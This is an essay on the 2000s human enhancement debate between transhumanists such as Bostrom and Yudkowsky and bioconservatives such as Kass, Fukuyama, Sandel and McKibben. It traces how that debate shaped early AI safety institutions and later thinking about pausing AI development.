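# The 2000s debate over human enhancement and its influence on AI safety

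## The two camps and how AI safety's founders came to be in one of them

The human enhancement debate was about whether people should use technology to change human nature. It took place mostly in the United States and Britain, among philosophers, doctors, theologians and political writers, and peaked in the 2000s. Human enhancement means using technology to raise human capacities or lifespan beyond the healthy norm, rather than to treat disease. A drug that restores a dementia patient's memory is a treatment, but it would be an enhancement if it gave a healthy student a far better memory than healthy people have. Some of the disputed techniques, such as testing embryos before implanting them in the womb, already existed. Others, such as halting ageing or copying a human mind into a computer, were speculative.

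Several advocates of enhancement also founded AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. The best known are Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI.

### The terms

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human biological limits. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that adults should have broad discretion over which technologies they apply to themselves ("morphological freedom") and that parents should normally decide which ones to use in having children ("reproductive freedom"). Bostrom's chief ally in the public argument was James Hughes, an American sociologist who wanted the state to regulate enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone.

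Bioconservatism is opposition to using technology to alter human nature. Bostrom put six writers in this camp, including Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist at the University of Chicago, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Suuronen's *What is Bioconservatism?* (2024) adds the American political philosopher Michael Sandel and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. These writers held different beliefs, and Bostrom thought that Kass's unease came from religious or half-religious sentiment while Fukuyama's had secular grounds. He admitted that any short description of either camp would gloss over real differences within it.

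Much of the argument concerned the posthuman, a possible future being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. In *Whereto Transhumanism?*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2007) collected transhumanists' own descriptions of such beings. They expected posthumans to resist disease and ageing, to surpass today's geniuses intellectually by as much as humans surpass other primates, and perhaps to leave their bodies behind and live as software. Both camps thought that technology might transform the human condition within the century, and Kass worried more that enhancement would work than that it would fail.

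Three more terms come from the same circle but concern machines and catastrophes. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's early term for advanced AI designed to be reliably good for humanity. He thought that simple rules of conduct, such as Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots, would have deadly unintended consequences. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. When Bostrom introduced that concept in 2002, he used the broader phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include posthumans.

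### From a mailing list to an institute for AI

Organised transhumanism began in California. Max More, a philosopher who had emigrated from Britain, and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute. ("Extropy" was their term for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.) The institute's e-mail list mattered more than the magazine or the institute itself. It began in 1991, according to More (1997) in *Extropy Institute information*, where he also listed the institute's goals as extending life, augmenting intelligence, moving off the planet and developing artificial intelligence. The list's subscribers saw AI as another way past human limits, alongside smart drugs and anti-ageing medicine. The group's politics were libertarian, and the magazine's advertised topics included how to abolish income tax.

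Hughes, a critic of those politics, wrote in his March 2002 essay *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that the list had thousands of subscribers and that most extropians had never met another extropian. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson took part in the list's discussions.

Early in 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that universities might take seriously, since outsiders had found the earlier groups cultish. Its main documents were a declaration and the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom wrote with help from Sandberg, More, Pearce and others. Hughes became its secretary in 2001 and gave it a constitution and local chapters. By the mid-2000s it had between 3,000 and 4,000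 members.

Yudkowsky's organisation grew out of the same list. In September 1999 he posted *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which asked subscribers how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute had started. The engineer Eric Drexler had co-founded the latter in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wanted to know who the first funders were, how the founders had incorporated and what volunteers did, and added that readers could guess why. The next year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The name refers to an idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the resulting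 break in human history the "Singularity".

The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". By its account, Yudkowsky came to see between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute then turned most of its research to that problem. The change may have been less sharp than this suggests. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so its founders had some concern for how the machine would behave while they were still trying to build it quickly.

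### Cloning, stem cells and the genome

Few people outside these circles took notice until biology supplied an occasion. In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from the cell of an adult, and newspapers at once began to discuss cloned children. Kass published an essay against human cloning that June. In November 1998 researchers in Wisconsin reported that they had grown human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body and which they had obtained by destroying embryos a few days old. The two issues soon ran together, because an embryo cloned from a patient might one day provide tissue that the patient's body would accept. Then in June 2000 the publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera announced a draft of the complete sequence of human DNA. (The project declared the sequence finished in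 April 2003.)

The question of posthumans reached Washington when it did largely because of cloning, the Human Genome Project and stem cell research. Cloning would have let parents determine a child's genes in advance, and the genome project encouraged people to think they might soon know which genes to choose, though neither was itself a form of enhancement. Opponents of abortion had a separate reason to care, because stem cell research destroyed embryos.

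On 9 August 2001, in his televised *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research*, President George W. Bush (2001) called the issue "one of the most profound of our time". Under his compromise, the government would fund research on existing stem cell lines, of which the White House (2001) counted more than 60 worldwide, but would not fund research on lines from newly destroyed embryos, the creation of embryos for research, or the cloning of human embryos for any purpose. Bush ended by announcing a council of scientists, doctors, lawyers and theologians, chaired by Kass, to advise on such matters.

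Bush formally created the President's Council on Bioethics on 28 November 2001 with an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Creation of the President's Council on Bioethics* (2001). Its first task was "fundamental inquiry" into the human and moral significance of the new science. Fukuyama and Sandel were both members. The council published a report on cloning in July 2002 and *Beyond Therapy*, a report on enhancement, in October 2003. It ended in June 2009, according to *The President's Council on Bioethics* in The New Atlantis.

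*The New Atlantis* was itself part of the debate. The journal of technology and ethics began publication in 2003 at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute in Washington. Its founding editor, Eric Cohen, worked closely with the council, which Hughes (2006) complained about in a survey of the opposition. Hughes identified 2002 as the landmark year. That year, Fukuyama published *Our Posthuman Future*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock published the opposing case in *Redesigning Humans*, and conservative Christians issued a manifesto on biotechnology and human dignity. McKibben's *Enough* followed in 2003.

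The transhumanists had far less standing than the council. About 130 people attended their Transvision conference in 2003, according to Reason's *Making the Future Safe*. Their opponents still noticed them. In July 2004 the Center for Bioethics and Culture (2004), a Christian group in California, used transhumanism to advertise a conference. It called the movement "explicitly eugenic" and warned that it made cloning look old-fashioned. The group named Bostrom as the movement's founder, although More and the extropians had come first. That autumn Fukuyama chose transhumanism as his entry in a magazine's collection of the world's most dangerous ideas.

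### The name "bioconservative"

Transhumanists first called their opponents by a ruder name, "bioLuddites", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In April 2002, Hughes (2002) applied it to the Center for Genetics and Society, a new organisation that was raising the alarm about genetic enhancement. In *BioLuddites publish primer on Enhancement Wars*, a message to the Extropians list, he described the center as "our specific political opposite". The center kept a list of advocates for a transhuman future, which included Hughes and Stock.

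Dale Carrico, a doctoral student in rhetoric at Berkeley who was sympathetic to enhancement, disliked the word "Luddite". He thought it slandered the historical Luddites, who had reason to fear for their livelihoods, and did not fit people who relied on modern medicine and were grateful for it. In December 2004, he wrote in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (Carrico, 2004) that he had lately been using "bioconservative" instead. He used it to describe hesitancy about technological development in general and strong opposition to modifying human beings in particular, whether from religious conservatives or from environmentalists on the left. It is uncertain who used the word first, but it spread quickly. Within weeks, *The Next Digital Divide* (Ford, 2005) reported it as the transhumanists' name for their enemies, along with "left luddites" and "technophobes".

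The name "bioconservative" described something real. According to Ford, the activist Jeremy Rifkin and other environmentalists joined anti-abortion groups in a 2002 petition against cloning, an alliance that the labels of left and right could not describe. A decade later, a review in Reason (2012) of a book by the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno still called the alliance "uneasy". But the term came mostly from their opponents, and few of the people it covered applied it to themselves. One exception was Habermas, who, according to Suuronen, said in 2011 that nobody could call him a conservative in politics but that he would "happily" accept "bioconservative".

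### The people in both fields

The transhumanists gained two more institutions, one of which became a centre of AI safety. In 2004 Hughes and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that argued for enhancement from the political centre and left; SourceWatch's *James Hughes (sociologist)* lists Hughes as its executive director. In 2005 Bostrom became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied existential risk, superintelligence and enhancement until the university closed it in 2024. When Agar surveyed the transhumanists in 2007, Bostrom was both running the Oxford institute and maintaining the *Transhumanist FAQ*.

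Four people matter most for the overlap:

- Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, wrote much of the philosophical defence of enhancement, defined existential risk, and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the danger of AI to a wide readership.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for transhumanism on the Extropians list and in essays, and founded the first organisation to treat the alignment of superintelligent AI as a technical problem.
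- Anders Sandberg helped to write the *Transhumanist FAQ* as a student in Sweden, and later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute on enhancement, the copying of minds into computers, and existential risk.
- Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, wrote a paper with Bostrom against status quo bias (an unjustified preference for a state of affairs because it is the existing one) in arguments over cognitive enhancement, and in 2020 published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk.

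Hanson and Drexler also belong on the list, though Hanson has generally been a critic of Yudkowsky's views on AI.

These people disagreed about danger even in the early days. Hughes wrote that extropians generally dismissed catastrophic risks because of a "millennial apocalyptic" faith in the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2002) replied on the list in January 2002, disputing the charge and calling the phrase prejudicial. The disagreement has grown since. In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the designer Natasha Vita-More, all once regulars on the list, met online to debate AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer sides with the transhumanists, reports that More focused on the people who will die of ageing if nobody builds advanced AI, while Yudkowsky said that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence by present methods.

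Yet even Yudkowsky's institute, which now expects human extinction by default, asks for a stop to AI development only "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". That would be a pause, whereas permanent renunciation would mean never building the technology, whatever anyone later learned about its safety. Some bioconservatives wanted something closer to renunciation for cloning and for inheritable changes to human genes. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their colleagues had spent years arguing against demands of that kind before most of them had much to say about stopping AI. Did siding with the transhumanists in the 2000s shape how they later thought about giving up AI?

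## The case against enhancement: Kass, Fukuyama, Sandel and McKibben

Most of the critics whom Bostrom and Yudkowsky set out to answer argued that people should refuse the technology even if it was safe and worked as its makers hoped. Kass (2003), in his essay *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, wrote that "the big issues have nothing to do with safety". Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, imagined a muscle-building gene therapy no riskier than weight training and still found something wrong with it. McKibben, in *More Than Enough*, a May 2003 article, thought that the best-case scenario for nanotechnology, in which engineers rearrange matter atom by atom without accidents, was also the worst case. Fukuyama gave more weight to unforeseen harm, but his main argument was about political equality.

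### Kass on repugnance

Kass had opposed cloning for thirty years before Dolly the sheep. In 1967 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, suggested in *The Washington Post* that cloning could preserve superior genes. Kass, then a molecular biologist at the National Institutes of Health, wrote to the paper arguing that programming human reproduction would dehumanize people. His best-known essay appeared in *The New Republic* in June 1997, and a law review printed a longer version the next year.

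In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) began with the words people used about human cloning, such as "grotesque" and "revolting". He thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words, though he admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. One of his examples was incest between father and daughter, even with consent. He wrote that nobody can give an argument equal to the horror of it, and that nobody distrusts the horror for that reason. Someone who objected only because of the genetic risks would seem to have missed the point. Kass put human cloning in the same class, and concluded that those who dismiss the widespread revulsion as timidity or superstition must bear the burden of proof.

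So repugnance counts as evidence, and other evidence might outweigh it. But it is hard to tell wise repugnance from the ordinary kind. Many white Americans once felt disgust at interracial marriage, and they learned nothing true from it. Kass denied that cloning repelled people merely because it was strange, but he offered no general test for telling the two kinds apart. He did offer reasons, and he spent much of the essay trying to work out what the disgust was about.

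The most important of these reasons is the distinction between begetting and making. A couple who conceive a child have someone who comes from what they are, as they came from their own parents, and they accept whatever child arrives. A maker works from a design and stands above the product. Parents who cloned a child, or picked its genes in some more advanced way, would stand above it in the same way, however well the child turned out. Kass called this despotism, though he allowed that it might be mild and benevolent. He wrote that most parents have hopes for their children, but cloning parents would have expectations, because they would have chosen the genotype of someone who had already lived a life. He added that a clone would be its parent's twin, which would confuse every other family relationship, and that the first attempts would be unethical experiments on the children.

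Defenders of cloning answered that it was only a small step beyond the fertility treatment and embryo screening that doctors already provided. Kass replied that the same reasoning would justify further steps. The law professor John Robertson had defended choices meant to ensure that a child would be healthy and have good chances in life. Kass argued that great height, beauty and genius would all improve a child's chances, so a principle that allowed a childless couple to clone would also allow parents to design their babies. He had no objection in principle to curing a genetic disease in an embryo, because doctors can use health as a standard for when to stop.

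### Kass on mastery and the finite life

In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003), Kass considered the usual objections to enhancement in general and found none of them sufficient. He argued that many good things carry risks that free people may accept, and that unfair advantage matters in sport and exams but much of life is not a competition. Complaints about unequal access seemed odd to him if the thing itself was bad, and he compared them to a diner's protest: "The food is contaminated, but why are my portions so small?" He took coercion more seriously, especially subtle pressure to conform, but he thought some unease would remain even if nobody felt any pressure.

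He also doubted that the distinction between therapy and enhancement was very useful. He asked whether growth hormone is therapy for a man with genetic dwarfism but not for a very short man who is merely unhappy about his height. He found some restorations of natural function dubious, such as enabling women to bear children after menopause, while some enhancements seemed harmless to him.

His own objection to many enhancements concerned how they work. People who face frightening things can understand how doing so builds courage, and they bring about the change themselves. A drug acts on the body whether or not the patient understands anything, and "a drug to induce fearlessness does not produce courage". He made exceptions here too. He did not think a surgeon who took a drug to steady the hand was cheating, because the drug does not perform the operation.

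Kass argued, following the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, that someone who can remake human nature without knowing what is good for human beings will remake it according to some impulse or desire. That impulse is itself part of nature, so the supposed master is still under nature's control. This argument helps to explain why Kass expected the pursuit of perfection to end in dehumanization. People would gain power over everything about themselves except the wants that directed the power, and they would reshape themselves to suit those wants. His model of this outcome was Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), whose citizens are healthy, contented and incapable of deep love or high ambition. In an interview published in First Things in 2006, he said that trying to manage all of life by technique also endangers family life, worship and self-government. He later objected, according to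 Reason's *On Human Dignity*, that transhumanists had no standard for judging in advance how a posthuman would be better than a human.

Kass argued that anyone who proposes to improve human beings needs some idea of what improvement is. This is probably his strongest argument, because it depends on neither disgust nor religion. But it does not show that people could never know enough to make modest changes. Parents act on partial knowledge of what is good whenever they bring up a child. Kass replied that parents usually draw on time-tested cultural teachings, and that nobody has such teachings about redesigning the species.

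Kass also held that ageing and death, which most people count among nature's worst features, are good for human beings. He made the case in a lecture in Jerusalem in May 2000, which the religious magazine First Things published a year later as *L'Chaim and Its Limits*. (*L'Chaim*, "to life", is a Jewish toast.) He did not mean that any particular death is good, least of all a child's. He meant that a life with a limit contains goods that an endless one would lack:

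- People might tire of their pleasures. Kass asked whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing 25 per cent more tennis.
- They would have less reason to take their time seriously. Homer's immortal gods are frivolous next to the mortals they watch.
- They might care less for beauty, and love one another less deeply, if they did not know that they would lose what they loved.
- They could not show the nobility of someone who risks or spends a life for a cause.

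He also argued, to readers who were sure they would never be bored, that the longing for immortality is really a longing for something else, such as complete love, wisdom or the presence of God, which more years of ordinary life cannot supply. He thought people who chase the extra years will neglect living well and become hostile to children, who arrive to take their place.

Kass granted that the desire to understand things and the best friendships might keep growing without a deadline, and these are large exceptions to his argument. The argument is stronger against immortality than against another twenty or thirty years of life, though he applied it to both. An American born in 2000 could expect to live almost thirty years longer than one born in 1900. Kass offered little evidence that this had done harm, apart from suggesting that people had grown more anxious about their health and that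 the young took longer to mature. His better point about modest extensions was that people who ask for ten more years can seldom explain why they would stop at ten.

These ideas shaped the work of the President's Council on Bioethics. In January 2003 its members discussed *Beyond Therapy*, a paper by Kass, their chairman, and that October they published a report with the same main title. Its central chapters covered better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. In each, the council asked what people might lose even if the technology gave them what they wanted. One example, which Kass had also used, was a drug that dulls painful memories. Kass thought that someone who has witnessed a murder ought to remember it as horrible. Like Kass, the council treated the distinction between therapy and enhancement as only a useful starting point, and it proposed no new laws.

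### Fukuyama on equal rights

Fukuyama was famous for arguing, at the end of the Cold War, that liberal democracy had no serious rivals left. In *Our Posthuman Future* he worried that biotechnology could undermine it by altering the people it was made for. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, his contribution to the magazine collection on dangerous ideas, put the central argument in two pages. It runs roughly as follows:

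1. In a liberal society, people have equal rights simply because they are human.
2. Those equal rights rest on a belief that all people share a human essence, which matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence.
3. Transhumanists want to change that essence.
4. If some people change it and others do not, the changed people may claim superior rights, and the others will have lost the ground on which they claimed equal ones.

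Fukuyama concluded that equality might be transhumanism's first victim. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, his country excluded women and black people, and it took long political struggles to include them. Fukuyama feared that enhancement would reopen the question of who counts as equal, most cruelly for people in the poorest countries, who could not afford the technology.

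In his book, Fukuyama called the shared essence "Factor X". It is what remains of a person after removing everything accidental, such as looks, class and talents, and it entitles the person to a minimum of respect. Philosophers had proposed reason, moral choice, language and feeling, among other things, but Fukuyama thought none of these was enough alone. If rights depended on reason, for instance, it would be hard to explain why cleverer people do not have more of them. He identified Factor X with all of these qualities combined in a whole human being, and he thought they depended on a genetic inheritance common to the species.

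This gave Fukuyama a reason to protect human nature, including its faults. In the 2004 essay, he argued that good and bad traits are linked. People who were never violent could not defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Removing one trait would change others, with results nobody could foresee. This argument does rely on danger, though he thought it was a danger that research could never fully remove. His argument about rights is separate and would stand even if every change went as planned.

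Its weak point is the fourth step, where Fukuyama mostly asked questions, such as what rights the enhanced would claim and whether everyone else would have to follow if some people moved ahead. It is plausible that the enhanced would claim superior rights, since people have often done so because of much smaller differences. The health lawyer George Annas and two colleagues even feared that humans and posthumans would try to exterminate each other. But a claim about what rights the enhanced would deserve needs some account of how much change would put a person outside the shared essence, and Factor X is too indefinite to supply one. Nobody could work out from it whether a much better memory would count, or a lifespan of 150 years. Bostrom (2004) also attacked the notion of an essence in his reply to Fukuyama, *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*

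In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama proposed that governments regulate biotechnology rather than stop it. They would ban reproductive cloning outright and hand most other techniques to a regulator, which would permit therapy and restrict enhancement. No American agency had that task. The Food and Drug Administration judged whether drugs were safe and effective, which left out the questions that worried him most. He knew that the line between therapy and enhancement was blurred, but he thought that officials and doctors drew such lines all the time, as when they decided who could have a stimulant like Ritalin. Such a rule might be workable, but it would permit some treatments that Kass thought degrading and restrict some enhancements that he thought harmless.

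### Sandel on giftedness

Sandel, who taught at Harvard, wrote the first version of his argument for the President's Council in 2002. He expanded it into the 2004 *Atlantic* essay and then a short 2007 book, according to The New York Sun's *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*. He had made his name by criticising liberals who think politics can stay neutral about how people should live, and his case against enhancement is similar in character. In the *Atlantic* essay, Sandel argued that people who felt uneasy about designer children used the language of autonomy and fairness because it was familiar, but that this language did not explain their unease.

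The argument from autonomy is that parents who design their child deny the child an open future. Sandel replied that this assumes other children choose their own traits, when they get them from a genetic lottery. The argument also doesn't explain why people are troubled by adults who alter only themselves. Sandel rejected the objection that enhancement is unfair as well, because some athletes have always had better genes than others, and people don't generally consider sport unfair because of this. That objection would also no longer apply if a treatment were safe and available to everyone.

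Sandel applied the same method to a real product, MicroSort, which a clinic in Virginia offered to parents who wanted to choose a child's sex before conception. It sorted sperm and destroyed no embryos. The clinic sold it only for balancing families, so parents could not use it to have son after son, and most customers had chosen girls. Sandel thought that these restrictions answered the familiar objections and helped to isolate any that remained.

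Sandel's remaining objection was to "hyperagency", an ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to serve our purposes and satisfy our desires. He thought people with this ambition lose sight of giftedness, the fact that human talents and children are not wholly our own doing. He quoted the theologian William F. May, who said that parenthood teaches an "openness to the unbidden". We choose our friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we love our children without having chosen them. Parents who design a child give up that openness. Sandel thought the wrong lay in their attitude, so it would remain even if they never tyrannised the child and the child never suffered.

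Sandel's other main example was sport. He argued that a genetically altered athlete shows too much striving, and that the alteration spoils a contest that exists partly to display natural gifts. He disagreed with the many people who object to drugs mainly because they let athletes win without effort. In his view, effort is not what people chiefly admire, since nobody believes that a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract.

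Good parents already shape their children with music lessons, tutors and tennis camps. Sandel agreed that genetic enhancement resembles the frantic management of children, but he saw this as a reason to worry about such parenting rather than to accept enhancement. He thought parents should love a child as it is and also help it do well. They should certainly treat its illnesses, since healing allows natural capacities to flourish.

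Sandel took a similar view of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who is born. Agar and other philosophers had defended a "liberal eugenics", in which parents would choose freely without state involvement. Sandel compared two sperm banks. A philanthropist opened one in 1980 to breed clever children from the sperm of Nobel laureates. The other, California Cryobank, looked for tall, brown-eyed, college-educated donors only because its customers wanted them. Sandel saw little moral difference, because both banks treated children as products of deliberate design.

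A religious person can object that losing the sense of giftedness would confuse our role with God's. For people who aren't religious, Sandel named three things that a society of masters would lose or distort.

Parents learn humility by caring deeply about children whose traits they cannot choose. They learn to live with the unexpected and carry the habit into the rest of life. Parents who could specify a child's traits would have less occasion to learn it.

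Sandel argued that enhancement would give people more to answer for. A coach can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, and one day might blame him for being too short. Parents would be responsible for every trait they had chosen or failed to choose for their children. Sandel considered it a blessing that we are not wholly responsible for the way we are.

Sandel argued that enhancement would weaken solidarity, and he compared society to an insurance pool. Healthy people buy insurance because they do not know who will fall ill, so they end up paying for the sick. If genetic tests could predict everyone's health, people with good prospects would leave the pool and costs for the rest would soar. Sandel thought that successful people similarly have reason to share their wealth because they owe their talents largely to luck. If enhancement led them to see those talents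 as achievements, he argued, they would think they owed the poor nothing.

The argument about solidarity is the most original of the three and the weakest. Sandel himself called the danger speculative. The argument also applies poorly to the case he cared most about, parents enhancing their children. A child whose parents bought her a talent for mathematics has done no more to earn it than a child born with one, and both have the same reason to think themselves lucky. The argument works better against adults who enhance themselves.

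Kass raised a different difficulty in response to the paper Sandel had written for the council. He agreed that enhancers lacked humility. But nature's gifts also include smallpox, malaria and cancer, Kass wrote, and people need more than gratitude to decide which gifts to accept and which to fight. They have to know what is good about human nature in particular. Sandel seems to concede the point when he says that healing lets natural capacities flourish, since this relies on an idea of what human capacities are supposed to be. Sandel mostly left that idea implicit, whereas Kass was willing to defend one at length.

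### Habermas and McKibben on freedom and limits

Habermas rested his case on autonomy. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) he argued that people whose parents had chosen their genes might be unable to see their lives as wholly their own. A child can argue with her parents about her upbringing and eventually reject it, but she cannot do the same with her genetic design. She also can never trade places with the designer, so the two do not stand as equals in the way that free citizens should. Habermas would have allowed parents to prevent serious disease, because they can presume that the child would consent. Sandel replied in his 2007 book that Habermas was right to oppose designing children but could not make the case from liberal principles alone.

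McKibben made a related argument in plainer language, for a much wider audience. He was known for *The End of Nature* (1989), an early popular book on global warming, and The Nation's *Germline Warfare* treated *Enough* as an extension of that work in which human nature was now under threat. The title of Salon's interview with him, *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003), sums up his position. He argued that a condition can be worth keeping even if we can imagine a better one, and that people who never decide they have enough will lose what they have.

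McKibben had read the transhumanists closely. In *Design-a-kid*, McKibben (2003) quoted a speech that More gave to the extropians in August 1999, written as a letter to Mother Nature. More thanked her briefly, complained about ageing, limited memory and poor impulse control, and announced amendments to "the human constitution". At the same conference, Bostrom predicted pleasures, loves and values beyond what present humans could reach. McKibben thought these speakers could discuss a posthuman future so casually because they saw nothing very significant in the human present.

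McKibben believed they had overlooked restraint. The beavers behind his house would rush to repair their dam whenever they heard water running out of it. People have a similar drive to do more, but they can also choose not to do something they are able to do. McKibben found this idea in many religions, and above all in the God of Genesis, who made the world, judged it good and stopped. In his account, human choices get their meaning from the tension between wanting more and holding back.

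In McKibben's view, enhancing embryos would end that pull. If parents engineered a child to be devout, she would pray because the proteins in her brain made her, and he could not see what her faith would then be worth. The opening of *Enough*, which ran in *The Guardian* as *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, describes a marathon he ran at 41, aiming for a time at the limit of his ability. He thought a runner whose parents had designed her for running would not question herself at mile 23. According to Leonardo Digital Reviews, the book also argues that modern life had already cut people off from the settings that once gave their lives meaning, and that germline engineering (inheritable changes to an embryo's genes) would take away the last source of meaning, the individual self.

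In *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*, McKibben and Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, debated whether germline engineering was an attack on liberty. McKibben told the magazine's readers that nobody had ever tried to exercise such power over another human being. He argued that a patient can stop taking Prozac, but no one can rebel against the proteins her own cells produce. Bailey replied that a child is no freer with random genes than with chosen ones, and that genes do not dictate how people use their abilities.

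Bailey's second point seriously weakens McKibben's argument. McKibben had taken his picture of total control from enthusiasts such as the geneticist Lee Silver, who promised it to parents. Later research has linked most personality traits to very many genes, each with a tiny effect. Parents might one day be able to shift such traits somewhat in a direction they liked, but their children would still have room for the inner struggle that McKibben wanted to protect.

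In McKibben's own description of *Enough*, robotics and nanotechnology, like genetic engineering, threaten to carry humanity past "a point of no return". Salon reported that he thought the word "human" might no longer apply if engineers combined all three. The book even raises the question of whether churches will one day debate baptising an artificially intelligent robot.

McKibben's objection to machines was different from his objection to designer babies. In *More Than Enough*, he described the "universal assemblers" that nanotechnologists hoped for, which would turn dirt into steak at the touch of a button and free everyone from work. He thought this would be a disaster, because "human meaning is produced by human effort". One of his neighbours grew organic potatoes and spent all year working out when to plant, water and pick. The man was not rich, but he seemed deeply happy. If a machine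 could make potatoes out of dirt, he would lose the purpose of his work. McKibben compared nanotechnology with nuclear weapons and wrote that some technologies are "too powerful to coexist with a human future". His argument about effort would also apply to an AI that could do everything people do, however safe and obedient it was.

### Where they disagreed

McKibben and Sandel objected to the engineered athlete for nearly opposite reasons. McKibben thought she had lost the struggle that gave her running its meaning, while Sandel thought she had carried the struggle too far. Kass stood somewhere between them. He thought disciplined effort was worth defending but was not the deepest issue, since many of the best activities in life, such as loving and learning, are not contests.

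They also differed over religion. Kass drew on the Hebrew Bible, Homer and Aristotle, and claimed to argue from natural reason. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, he was arguing with other Jews. He recalled that neither of the two rabbis who testified on cloning to a federal commission in 1997 was especially troubled by it, and that a professor at a rabbinical seminary later told him Judaism would welcome the pursuit of immortality. Sandel thought the sense of giftedness was partly religious but that unbelievers could share it. Fukuyama's magazine essay does not appeal to God. McKibben valued the religious tradition of restraint but rejected fundamentalism. Russell Moore, a conservative Baptist theologian, wrote in *enough is not enough* (Moore, 2007) that he could hardly imagine having less in common with anyone than with McKibben, but found himself saying "Amen" to much of McKibben's book.

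They differed even more in politics. Kass blamed the sexual revolution, feminism, the gay rights movement and easy divorce for making cloning harder to oppose. McKibben welcomed feminists as allies of environmentalists and some conservatives against designer babies. Sandel used his argument from solidarity to defend sharing wealth with the poor, a subject that Kass treated as important but beside the point. In the spring of 2003, Kass also complained in print that environmentalists urged caution about interfering with every part of nature except human nature. That same spring McKibben, a leading environmentalist, published a book urging caution about interfering with human nature.

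All four rejected cloning as a way to have children, but they agreed on little else that the law should forbid. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, Kass supported a bill in Congress to ban the cloning of human embryos even for research. He believed that the eugenic revolution would have begun once laboratories had produced such embryos. In July 2002, the President's Council unanimously favoured a ban on cloning to produce children but split over cloning for research. Ten members, including Kass and Fukuyama, wanted a four-year moratorium on it, while seven, including Sandel, would have let it go ahead under regulation. Sandel's *Atlantic* essay objects to enhancement but does not call for any new prohibition.

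McKibben drew the line elsewhere, at designer babies. In *Design-a-kid*, he accepted gene therapy for patients and the screening of embryos for diseases such as cystic fibrosis. He was even willing to let researchers clone embryos for stem cells once the government had safeguards to stop anyone from growing one into a baby, and he supported a moratorium until then. But he asked people to refuse designer babies permanently, because no safeguard could have answered his objection to them.

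## The case for enhancement: Bostrom, Hughes and Yudkowsky

Kass had argued that anyone who proposes to improve human beings needs some idea of what improvement is. Bostrom answered that people do not yet know how good a life can be and should try to find out. Hughes wanted individuals to decide for themselves, with a state that kept the technology safe and covered the cost for those who could not afford it. Yudkowsky thought that people already knew from ordinary life what was good and had only to apply it consistently.

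### Bostrom on unexplored ways of living

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) compared humans to chimpanzees, whose brains cannot grasp human philosophy or the subtleties of human friendship. He saw no reason to think that human biology limits people any less. The thoughts, feelings and activities open to people are presumably a tiny part of what is physically possible, he argued, and some of the rest may be extremely valuable. He pointed out that seven or eight decades are often too few to finish one large project, and that people cannot sense magnetism or electricity as some animals do. He also thought that philosophers may have failed to settle old philosophical questions because human brains are not good enough.

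Bostrom asked what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they were still alive and healthy. They might have turned into grumps who talked only about their youth, or they might have matured as artists in ways nobody can now imagine. Bostrom claimed only that nobody can rule out the happier outcome, and that this is a reason to develop the means of finding out. But nobody can rule out that posthuman lives would be dreadful either, so the argument supports careful exploration more than it supports any particular change. Bostrom himself recommended small steps.

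Bostrom used a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis to explain why present humans should care about posthuman goods, even if those goods are beyond human understanding. On this theory, something is a value for a person exactly when she would want to want it if she were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. String quartets, for example, might be a value for someone who has never heard one. Posthuman goods could likewise be values for people alive now, so pursuing them need not mean favouring some superior species over human beings.

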